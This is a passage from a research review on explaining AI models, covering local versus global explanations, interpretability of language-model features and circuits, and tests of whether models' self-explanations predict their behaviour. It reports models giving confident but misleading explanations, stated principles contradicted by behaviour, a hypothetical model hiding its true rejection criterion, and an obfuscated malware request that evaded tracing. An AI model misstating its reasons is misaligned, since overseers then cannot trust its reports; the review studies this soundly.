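For two of the six defendants, changing race alone would have reversed the prediction. Participants rated how fairly the software made each prediction on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave lower ratings for these two defendants than for the others, and the gap was larger with local explanations than with global ones. The gap differed most clearly between the local list of changes and the global list of features (p = 0.02). Two other comparisons of a local with a global style were marginally significant (p = 0.07 for both).

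This makes sense because the local list directly shows that a different race would have changed the prediction. With a global list, participants had to work out that this defendant was close enough to the boundary for race to matter. The local list lowered ratings mainly among participants who already thought using race was unfair, and much less among the third who thought it was fair or were neutral.

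Dodge and colleagues showed half of the participants a version of the model trained on data processed to reduce racial bias, and these participants rated it as fairer on average. So people could detect a problem with the whole model to some extent, although this result alone doesn't show which scale of explanation is best for detecting it. Global explanations also made people who already trusted machine learning even more confident that the predictions were fair.

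The local explanations could reveal the unfair cases because Dodge and colleagues had deliberately included them. They found only 23 such cases among about 1,000 defendants, but a third of the six cases each participant saw were unfair. Someone who read six explanations chosen at random would have about a 13% chance of seeing even one. Participants who took their six cases as typical would have greatly overestimated how often race decided the outcome.

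Local explanations also did better in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), which asked experts what explanations should provide under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Some experts found a global SHAP explanation completely unhelpful for understanding a single decision, while most found a local one helpful to some degree. But local explanations are meant for explaining single decisions.

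Other studies disagree about whether global explanations add anything when people already have local ones. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) report that global explanations improved people's understanding and kept them from trusting the model too much in some studies, but only added to the workload in others. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute this difference to the task. When people use structured data to predict something uncertain, such as whether someone will reoffend, they can't easily check a prediction themselves, so it helps to know how the model works overall. If the model instead highlights part of a text, people can read the passage and decide.

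This is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Ziadeh and Knoche cite only two studies on each side of the disagreement about understanding and workload. Their overview lists one of the two studies that found no benefit as using structured data, which doesn't fit the pattern. They also say in one place that a study found global explanations improved understanding and trust, and in another that the same study found they had no effect. The participants may matter as much as the task. According to the survey, experts in a field rely more on global explanations because they can judge single cases from the raw data, but only 12 of the 41 papers it reviewed tested the experts the system was intended for.

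The disagreement probably comes more from the question people are asked than from the type of data. Ziadeh and Knoche recommend global explanations for tasks like predicting reoffending from structured data, but Dodge and colleagues found that local ones worked better on that task when they asked people about the fairness of individual predictions. A direct test would give people either local or global explanations of one model, then ask both groups to predict its output for new cases and describe its general behaviour.

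Two recent experiments used both local and global visualisations, but neither settles how the two compare. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), with 196 usable responses, compared people who saw only accuracy percentages with people who also saw both kinds of visualisation, so it can't separate their effects. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people four local and three global visualisations, with and without explanations written by a large language model. The written explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and the gain was similar for local and global visualisations. But each visualisation concerned a different model and subject, so the ratings don't show which kind people understand better.

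Truss and colleagues measured understanding by asking people how far they agreed with the statement "I understand how the model works". Average agreement was highest (4.26) for a biography with the words that influenced one prediction highlighted, and lowest (3.32) for a chart of SHAP values across a whole dataset. The highlighted biography is much easier to read, but it contains far less information about how the model treats other people. They did not test how well people could predict the model's output, so it is unknown whether people's confidence was justified.

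## Which inputs an account of a language model's internals covers

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of the computation inside a model. Its researchers describe what the model's parts do, rather than how its predictions depend on its inputs. Every input passes through the same network, but an account of the network may not apply to every input. Different inputs use different parts, and researchers learn what a part does by observing it on a limited selection of inputs.

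A *neuron* is one unit of the network, and its *activation* is the number it outputs for a given piece of text. A *learned feature* is a pattern across many neurons. Researchers extract these features because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that finds such features by learning to rebuild the model's activations from only a few of them at a time. A *circuit* is a set of the model's components and the connections between them that together produce a particular behaviour, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.

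Researchers label each feature in words, and the label covers the inputs on which it correctly predicts whether the feature is active. A circuit covers the prompts on which it reproduces the model's behaviour without the rest of the network.

### Labels based on the strongest activations

To label a neuron or feature, researchers usually run the model on a large collection of text, find the passages with the highest activations, and note what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the label can depend on the collection. For neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model, the highest activations among 164,246 Quora questions came from questions about what a song meant. Among Wikipedia sentences, they came from reports of events on particular dates, and among sentences from novels, they came from descriptions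 of someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences in each set shared a pattern. The annotators didn't know whether a set contained the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly or a random selection. Two annotators both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), but for only 4 of 29 random sets (14%). Across the four collections of sentences they used, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

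Annotators also found patterns for 27 of 33 random directions (82%), which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons, so a clear pattern among ten sentences is weak evidence that a neuron stands for one concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues think these patterns appear mainly because BERT represents similar sentences in similar ways. The sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble one another, but they differ from one collection to another. Ten sentences are also only 0.006% of the Quora questions.

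Another of their tests used all the sentences. They sorted each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation, then checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In any single collection, it did so for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce in four collections at once, so BERT has some general patterns, but most patterns found in one collection don't hold in all four.

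### Testing a label at all levels of activation

A label can also fail within a single collection, because weak activations may have a different cause from strong ones. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of 100,000 passages, strongly on 100 and weakly on 900, and its label is "song titles". The label fits 95 of the strong passages and 270 of the weak ones. It also fits 235 passages on which the feature is inactive. Different tests then give very different scores:

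| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of strongly active passages that fit the label | 95% |
| Share of all active passages that fit the label | 37% |
| Share of passages fitting the label on which the feature is active | 61% |
| Share of all passages for which the label correctly predicts "active" or "inactive" | 99% |

The label's 99% accuracy is useless here because a label that predicted "inactive" for every passage would be right just as often. An evaluation needs random passages to find cases where the label fits but the feature is inactive, and passages from every level of activation to find active cases that the label misses. If strong activations are ten times as large as weak ones, the label accounts for 64% of the feature's total activation. A claim that a label explains some share of a feature's activations should therefore specify whether that is a share of active passages or of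 total activation.

In *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) show readers passages from all levels between a feature's maximum activation and zero. They extract features with a *cross-layer transcoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to imitate the outputs of some of the model's layers. They acknowledge that their labels are typically much too coarse to account for a feature's exact activations, and that weak activations often mix several meanings. For example, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" but more strongly active on "synergy", so someone who labelled it from its strongest activations would miss its role in a question about Jordan.

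Arithmetic is an unusual case in which Ameisen and colleagues could check their feature labels completely. They ran Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. This exposed mistakes in labels they had based on ordinary text. They had taken one feature to mean that the sum ends in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Of the 10,000 sums, 1,000 end in 5, but only 200 add a 6-ending number and a 9-ending number, counting both orders, so the mistaken label would have a precision of at most 20%. They expect such errors to be worse in areas like refusals, where nobody can list all the inputs.

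A label may also cover more inputs than any single feature does. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promoted "during" was active on only some of the prompts, and features seemed to become more specific as the transcoder grew. Larger transcoders also imitate the model more closely, so a researcher who wants to capture more of the computation may have to accept features that each apply to fewer inputs.

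### How much of the computation the features capture

Even if every feature in a dictionary is labeled perfectly, the dictionary could leave out half of the model's computation. A nearly complete dictionary could also have wrong labels.

Ameisen and colleagues measured the second kind of coverage by replacing the layers that the transcoder imitates with the transcoder. When they did this in a small 18-layer model, using a transcoder with 10 million features, the modified model predicted the same next word or word fragment as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. They included only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so the figure would probably differ for ordinary text. The average normalised error in imitating the layers' outputs was about 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

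To study a single prompt, they add terms that exactly correct the transcoder's errors on that prompt. They also hold the model's *attention patterns* fixed, which determine how much each word draws on earlier words. The corrected version reproduces the model's output perfectly on that prompt only because they built it to do so, so the match is no evidence of agreement on any other prompt. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

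Nobody can interpret the corrections, so they show how much the features leave unexplained. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that someone can trace back through features to the words of the prompt. It was 0.61 for one sample prompt. If the features' labels were right for 80% of that share, a reader would have a correct account of only about 49% of the total influence on the output (0.61 × 0.80).

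Explanations cover much less of the model's computation on some prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malicious software disguised with scrambled capital letters, the explanation consisted almost entirely of correction terms at the scrambled words, and they couldn't trace why the model refused. An average over ordinary prompts would be a poor guide to such cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

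### How faithful a circuit is, on average and for each prompt

Circuits have their own measure of fidelity, usually called *faithfulness*. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, explain it with the agreement of subjects and verbs. The original prompt is "The book on the table", and an altered prompt has "books" instead of "book". The score is the total probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs. To test a circuit, researchers run the original prompt but hold all the connections outside the circuit at the values they had for the altered prompt. Then

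faithfulness = (circuit's score − model's score on the altered prompt) / (model's score on the original prompt − model's score on the altered prompt)

Suppose the model scores 0.6 on the original prompt and −0.4 on the altered one, and the circuit scores 0.4. The circuit recovers 0.8 of the 1.0 difference between the model's two scores, so its faithfulness is 80%. A value of 100% means the circuit scores the same as the whole model. Values above 100% are also errors, because the circuit's score then overshoots the model's.

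A circuit's average faithfulness can hide large errors on individual prompts. Suppose a circuit recovers 20% of the model's behaviour on five prompts and 180% on another five. Its mean faithfulness is 100%, although it is off by 80 percentage points on every prompt. If a prompt counts as covered only when the circuit is within 20 points of 100%, the circuit covers none of them.

Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, propose a measure that prevents this cancellation, called *normalised deviation faithfulness* (NDF):

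NDF = 1 − min(|model's score − circuit's score| / |model's score on the original prompt − model's score on the altered prompt|, 1)

In the example, NDF is 0.2 for each of the ten prompts, whether the circuit recovers 20% or 180%, so the average is also 0.2.

The usual measure can also pool the prompts by adding up the scores before dividing, which gives more weight to prompts on which the model's score changes more. If the score changes by 0.8 on each of the first five prompts and by 0.2 on each of the other five, the pooled faithfulness is (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 180%) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 52%. The same circuit on the same ten prompts could therefore have a reported faithfulness of 100%, 52% or 20%.

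Dividing by the change in the model's score inflates the circuit's error when that change is small. For one multiple-choice question about marketing, the model scored −0.04 on the original and −0.16 on the altered version, while Wu and Barez's circuit scored 0.10. They report a faithfulness of 215% and an NDF of 0. The circuit was off by 0.14, a modest error had the model's score changed by 1. Wu and colleagues argue that extremely poor results for single prompts often arise this way, and that most of the variation between prompts is harmless. They are probably right about the extremes, but a small change in the model's score can't explain why a circuit is 80 points off where that score changes a lot. Reporting the plain difference in scores alongside the ratio would distinguish the two cases.

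### One circuit for a task or one for each prompt

Researchers usually look for a single circuit for a whole task. They score how much each connection matters on each prompt, average the scores over many prompts, and keep the connections with the largest averages. A connection that is essential for only a few prompts can be left out. For instance, a connection that scores 10 on a tenth of the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 1, so it ranks below one that scores 2 on every prompt.

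When Wu and Barez applied a standard method for finding circuits, the circuits for single prompts did worse than the circuit for a whole task, even though a circuit should be easier to find when it has to account for only one case. They used GPT-2 Small, a model with 32,491 connections, and allowed each circuit 1,000. The task, called indirect object identification, was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The task-wide circuit recovered about 65% of the model's performance over the dataset, while single-prompt circuits recovered less than 50% on average. The comparison may favor the task-wide circuit, because errors in opposite directions can cancel when performance is measured over the whole dataset. Wu and Barez also suggest that importance scores from one prompt are noisy, and that averaging removes some of the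 noise.

One method is to reword the prompt nine times, find a circuit from each of the ten versions, test every circuit on the original prompt, and keep the best. In a test with the model Llama 3.2 1B on questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, circuits with 5,000 connections (1.3% of the total) had an average NDF of 0.6. The standard method needed about 200,000 connections to match that score.

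They describe this as recovering about 60% of the model's performance, but an average NDF of 0.6 could arise in several ways. The circuits might recover 60% on every question, or 140% on every question, or match the model exactly on six questions in ten and fail completely on the others. Each circuit is also claimed to cover only one prompt, so the average describes how well the method does over many questions, not the coverage of any one circuit.

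The best of ten circuits may produce the right answer by luck. Wu and Barez checked this for one prompt in the name task, using circuits of about 500 connections. The circuits from the prompt and its variants shared 66 connections with each other and with the task-wide circuit, which suggests a common core. In a separate test, they used 32 prompts on which GPT-2 Small showed a strong gender bias. Switching off the gender-related features in the best circuit reduced the bias by 0.81 in the model's raw scores, compared with 0.23 for the worst circuit. This suggests that more faithful circuits identify parts that matter more for the prompt, though Wu and Barez kept only prompts whose best circuit had an NDF above 0.8.

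### Whether a circuit survives a change of wording

The circuit for the name task is one of the most closely studied, and early tests on changed prompts disagreed about how far it extends. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 Small reused all the circuit's components on variants of the prompts, adding only connections from the input. The model also succeeded on variants where the algorithm researchers had attributed to the circuit should have failed, so the components covered more prompts than the explanation of how they work. However, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2024 study in which the circuit failed systematically on some ordinary inputs.

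Newer work tests both circuits and the procedure for finding them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, and notes that researchers seldom report how uncertain that estimate is. Wu and colleagues found circuits using four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same dataset. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Their new method of scoring connections gave circuits that overlapped at least as much as those from the leading method, and often more.

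Wording still affected circuits under better scoring. When Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subjects and verbs in GPT-2 Small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that a circuit covering the whole task may be impossible to find, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. An average over a few templates would then describe only those templates, weighted by how often the researchers used each one.

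Finding different circuits for different inputs may not mean that a model uses different mechanisms for them. Bayat Makou and colleagues asked models to copy sequences of words and varied how common the words were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits differed depending on how common the words were, but they also differed between repeated runs under the same conditions. Circuits found with rare words worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also built a task in which models did use different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference.

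Two circuits can therefore look different and still cover the same prompts. The findings don't directly conflict, because changing a sentence's structure may affect the computation more than substituting rarer words does, and an overlap near zero is harder to dismiss as noise. But overlap only measures which connections two circuits share, so measuring coverage requires running each circuit on the other's prompts, in the same way that one loan applicant's formula can be tested on another applicant.

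A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which connections researchers leave active. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search did not select. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, this raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A high accuracy obtained this way may be that of a much larger circuit than the one in the published diagram.

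*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, finds no consensus on how to judge whether an account of a model's internals is complete or generalisable. It suggests a counterpart to R² that measures the share of variance a circuit explains. This would make studies easier to compare, but a single R² would hide which prompts the circuit gets wrong, as it did for the two groups of loan applicants.

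### Attribution graphs and the choice of case studies

Ameisen and colleagues combine features and circuits in *attribution graphs*, which trace how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

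Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify precisely. They tried prompts that interested them and judged for themselves what was satisfying, so the figure doesn't estimate the share of users' prompts that the method could explain. Even for the successes, they say, the published findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

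A common reason the graphs fail is that they take attention patterns as given. In one multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, 1945 was option B and the model answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this limitation made the graphs essentially useless.

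The published case studies are successes, and Lindsey and colleagues call them a biased sample. They present the cases as existence proofs, and the selection does not weaken them for that purpose. For instance, one well-tested example is enough to refute the claim that a language model never plans ahead. In their example, the model had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the line. Suppressing or replacing these features changed how the line ended.

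Estimating how often the model plans requires also counting the cases where the analysis found no planning. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. For the other half, they can't tell whether the model didn't plan or the transcoder lacked the necessary features. Similarly, two prompts that activate different features may still share an underlying mechanism, so they treat the generalisation they find across prompts as a lower bound.

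Intervention experiments make the successful cases more credible. The researchers chose their labels and groups of features before measuring the effects of intervening, which left them less room to fit the explanation to the results. But they typically tried interventions at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect, so the experiments are better evidence that a mechanism exists than of how strongly it influences the output.

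The main improvement since then is that more people can examine more prompts with less manual work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software that produces attribution graphs for publicly available models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) introduces a method in which a language model writes four or five related prompts for each original, keeping the sentence structure but changing the subject matter. Checking a feature on these prompts can correct a label that fits only the original. But because the structure stays the same, these prompts can't show whether the account still holds under the kind of rewording that changed the circuits in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

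*ADAG* (2026) automates the entire analysis. Earlier researchers had read the graphs for questions like the one about Dallas by hand, and had found very similar two-step circuits in Claude Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. ADAG uses a whole dataset of questions about capitals. It traces the features, sorts them into 64 groups and describes each group in words. The account therefore covers a stated set of questions, and researchers can count how many of them the two-step explanation works for and how many it doesn't.

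## How well a language model's own explanation predicts its other answers

Anyone can ask a language model to explain its answer, even without access to the model's internals. The explanation often contains general claims that also apply to other questions. For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork for religious reasons. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered the opposite. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* to introduce a test of *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well an explanation lets people infer the model's answers to related questions.

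### Precision and generality

The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes related questions that the explanation might help with.
3. A person or a second model (the *simulator*) works out which answer the explanation implies for each related question. If it implies none, they discard the question.
4. The original model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the inferred ones.

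Two measures summarise the results:

precision = the share of inferred answers that match the model's actual answers

generality = 1 − the average similarity between two questions for which the explanation implies an answer

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. We then ask it ten related questions:

| "Can … fly?" | Inferred answer | Model's answer |
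|---|---|---|
| Sparrows, owls, gulls, parrots, swans | Yes | Yes |
| Penguins, ostriches | Yes | No |
| Bats, bees, squirrels | None | Not needed |

The explanation implies an answer to seven questions and correctly predicts the model's answer to five, so its precision is 5/7, or 71%. One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the total number of distinct words in the two questions, ignoring common words like "can". "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can owls fly?" share one word out of three, as does every other pair among the seven, so generality is 1 − 1/3, or 67%.

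Generality does not measure coverage. It would still be 67% if the explanation had implied answers only for sparrows and owls. The share of questions with an implied answer (70%) is closer to claimed coverage, and the share with a correct implied answer (50%) is closer to verified coverage, but both describe only these ten questions. Precision also describes only these questions, although it otherwise resembles the sufficiency of a rule. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which questions the language models generate, and recommend that developers choose questions relevant to their own application.

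### The first results

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, and on predicting which of two responses to a post people would prefer. They compared *chain-of-thought* explanations, where the model writes its reasoning before answering, with *post-hoc* explanations, which it writes afterwards. People made the inferences for StrategyQA, and GPT-4 made them for the preference task. The table shows precision.

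| Task | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post hoc | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Preferred response | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Writing the reasoning before the answer made little difference. In a check on the method, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when a model had to explain the answer it had not chosen, so the test can detect bad explanations.

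Explanations that people found convincing were not more precise. People rated how factually correct and coherent each explanation was, and these ratings had a correlation of only about 0.02 with precision. Different people's ratings of the same explanations had a correlation of about 0.38, so noisy ratings can't account for the result. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the models' behaviour easier to predict. Precision was also almost unrelated to generality.

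These models are now old, and the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how well people would have done with no explanation. An explanation with 71% precision can be worse than none. In the bird example, someone who relied on the explanation would predict five of the seven answers correctly, while someone who used their own knowledge that penguins and ostriches can't fly would predict all seven.

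### Recent tests with a baseline

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, have simulators predict each answer both with and without the explanation. Even without it, the simulator sees the original question and the model's answer to it. They define

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 100% means the explanations eliminated all errors, and a negative gain means they added errors. Mayne and colleagues turned seven tabular datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease. In most of the datasets, the related question described another real case that differed in at most two features. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Five language models served as simulators, including four of the 18. The table shows average results for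 some of the models.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

All 18 models had a positive gain, and the best explanations eliminated about a third of the errors. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues also varied how many features could differ between the two cases, up to five. The gain shrank as the cases grew less alike, so these explanations, like local feature weights, are most reliable for cases close to the original.

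The gain varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of its answers to moral dilemmas made predictions worse, with a gain of −30%.

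For 6% to 15% of question pairs, depending on the model, all five simulators were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, but an explanation can meet their definition even if the simulators would have been wrong without it.

Explanations were less useful in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which studied unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted how Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B would respond to altered prompts. The models' ordinary explanations did not improve predictions over the transcript alone. After further training, the models gave explanations that helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because these contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Self-explanations probably work better on tabular cases, because each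 case has only a few features and the model can state which ones mattered.

Free-text answers also need a looser standard, since nobody can predict their exact wording. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, split each of GPT-4 Turbo's explanations into separate pieces of information, then measured precision, the share of those pieces that appeared in its output for a related input. Precision was 81% to 89% for news summaries and 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. They did not compare these results with predictions made without explanations. One piece of information in some of the summary explanations was that the summary should include the key event, which readers would expect of any summary.

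### Tests with people

Most of these studies use language models as simulators, but people may benefit less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions based on StrategyQA. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4% with explanations, about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could well be chance. Yet the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Similarly, people in the loan experiment overestimated what they had learned from SHAP values.

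In the same study, explanations raised a weaker language model's prediction accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Both models first had to decide whether they could infer an answer, so part of their gain may come from attempting more predictions. Their predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, so their gains are poor evidence of how much an explanation helps people.

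The volunteers' comments suggest that they did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the follow-up question. They were often unsure when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't addressed. Some abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

### Where the gain comes from

High precision may only mean that the questions are easy. Comparing predictions made with and without the explanation addresses this, and the comparison is more sensitive when it includes more cases that the model gets wrong. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) did both for text classifiers in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. The classifier got half of the test cases wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would predict only 50% of its outputs.

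Even so, simulators that saw only the task description and class names scored above 70% on several datasets. To reach 70%, they had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations usually changed few of their predictions. The explanations came from other methods and models, not from the classifiers themselves, and the simulators had at most 15 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to self-explanations read by stronger models.

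An explanation can also help by giving the simulator information about the task rather than about the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues substituted explanations from models of other families that had given the same answer. These gave 88% to 95% of the gain from the model's own explanations, so most of the benefit didn't depend on which model wrote the explanation. The model's own explanations were still better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain.

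*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a larger difference for three small open models asked about Wikipedia passages. Llama 3 8B's chain of thought raised the accuracy of predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so about three quarters of the gain required no information specific to Llama. The three models' post-hoc explanations raised accuracy by only 3 to 4 points, perhaps because they contained less information about the passage.

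Finally, an explanation may give away the answer. Poché and colleagues replaced class names with labels such as "Class_0", so simulators had to learn what each label meant from examples and explanations. They also tested an "explanation" that only named the class, for instance by associating Class_0 with "surgeon". It scored higher than every real concept-based method, although it contained no information about how the classifier works. They recommend including such a baseline whenever a test hides the class names.

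A similar problem arises with self-explanations when the model gives the same answer to the related question as to the original. In the experiments by Mayne and colleagues, the simulator, Qwen3-32B, predicted changes too often. Without explanations, it predicted a different answer in 38.8% of the cases where the model had repeated its original one. With explanations, it did so in 20.4%. The simulator's overall accuracy rose by 11.9 points. If about 65% of related questions had the same answer as the original, the drop in these errors would account for all of that gain.

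That could still reflect real information, since a good explanation shows which changes don't matter. But a simulator might also stick with the original answer after reading a text that only argues for it. Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by testing such a text as a baseline and by reporting accuracy separately for questions where the model's answer changes.

### Predicting other answers and reporting the cause of this one

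An explanation can predict a model's other answers well and still be wrong about why the model gave the original answer. Suppose a language model rejects every loan application that contains the word "freelance" and approves the rest, but gives unstable income as the reason for its rejections. If 95% of applicants with unstable incomes use the word and 95% of the others don't, the explanation predicts 95% of the decisions. Deleting the word from a rejected application without changing the income would show that the explanation is false, because the model would then approve the application.

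An explanation can also accurately describe how a model reached one answer without letting a reader predict its other answers. Mayne and colleagues discuss an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. This may be exactly how the model reached its answer, but a reader can't infer from it whether the model would also say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because the explanation doesn't include the weight the model would assign to the bill.

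Researchers disagree about how closely an explanation's usefulness for prediction is connected to its faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Hong and Roth, in the study with volunteers, do not claim that the explanations describe the model's decision process, and they note that an explanation can improve predictions while being persuasive rather than diagnostic. Their caution seems right, because an explanation from another model, which had no access to the original model's reasoning, produced most of the same improvement.

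The extra gain from a model's own explanations is better evidence that they contain something specific to that model. For instance, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short tenure, while Claude cited a combination of factors, including low salary and an entry-level position. For a similar employee with longer tenure and more education, all five simulators predicted the model's answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

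Mayne and colleagues take the extra gain as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But the same training could make a model both weigh tenure heavily and mention it often, even if the model can't observe its own reasoning. The related cases in their study can also differ in two features at once, so a correct prediction doesn't establish which feature caused the change. Testing whether a cited factor caused an answer requires changing that factor alone, and then changing other factors while keeping it fixed.

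Prediction may be enough for some purposes. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes training models to give explanations that let an outside simulator predict their behaviour. In one example, a model says that it refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but if the explanation is accurate, an auditor can tell which harmless prompts the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will answer. The auditor doesn't need to know what computation produces the refusals, as long as the rule keeps holding for new prompts.

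## How to measure and report coverage

The statement "this explanation has 35% coverage" is hard to interpret, because the same explanation can have many different coverage figures. Suppose the bank fitted the line 1.1*x* to an earlier year's applicants, and wants to report how many of its current applicants the line is right about. It could publish the following:

| Item | Entry for the line 1.1*x* |
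|---|---|
| Population | This year's 1,000 applicants: 700 salaried, 300 self-employed |
| Unit counted | People, not applications |
| Choice of cases | 200 applicants drawn at random |
| Fidelity measure | Difference between the line's score and the model's |
| Tolerance | 0.5, chosen before the test |
| Claimed coverage | 100% |
| Verified coverage | 35% (70 of 200), 95% interval 29% to 42% |
| Salaried | 42% (59 of 140), interval 34% to 50% |
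| Self-employed | 18% (11 of 60), interval 11% to 30% |
| Unexplained | 130 of 200; direction of income's effect wrong for all self-employed applicants |

### Which cases the figure counts

Without the first entry, another bank that used the same model might assume that the line was right for 35% of its own applicants. If 30% of them were salaried and 70% self-employed, the line would be right for only about 0.3 × 42% + 0.7 × 18% ≈ 25%. The other bank can estimate this from the report's results by group if it assumes that incomes within each group are similar at both banks.

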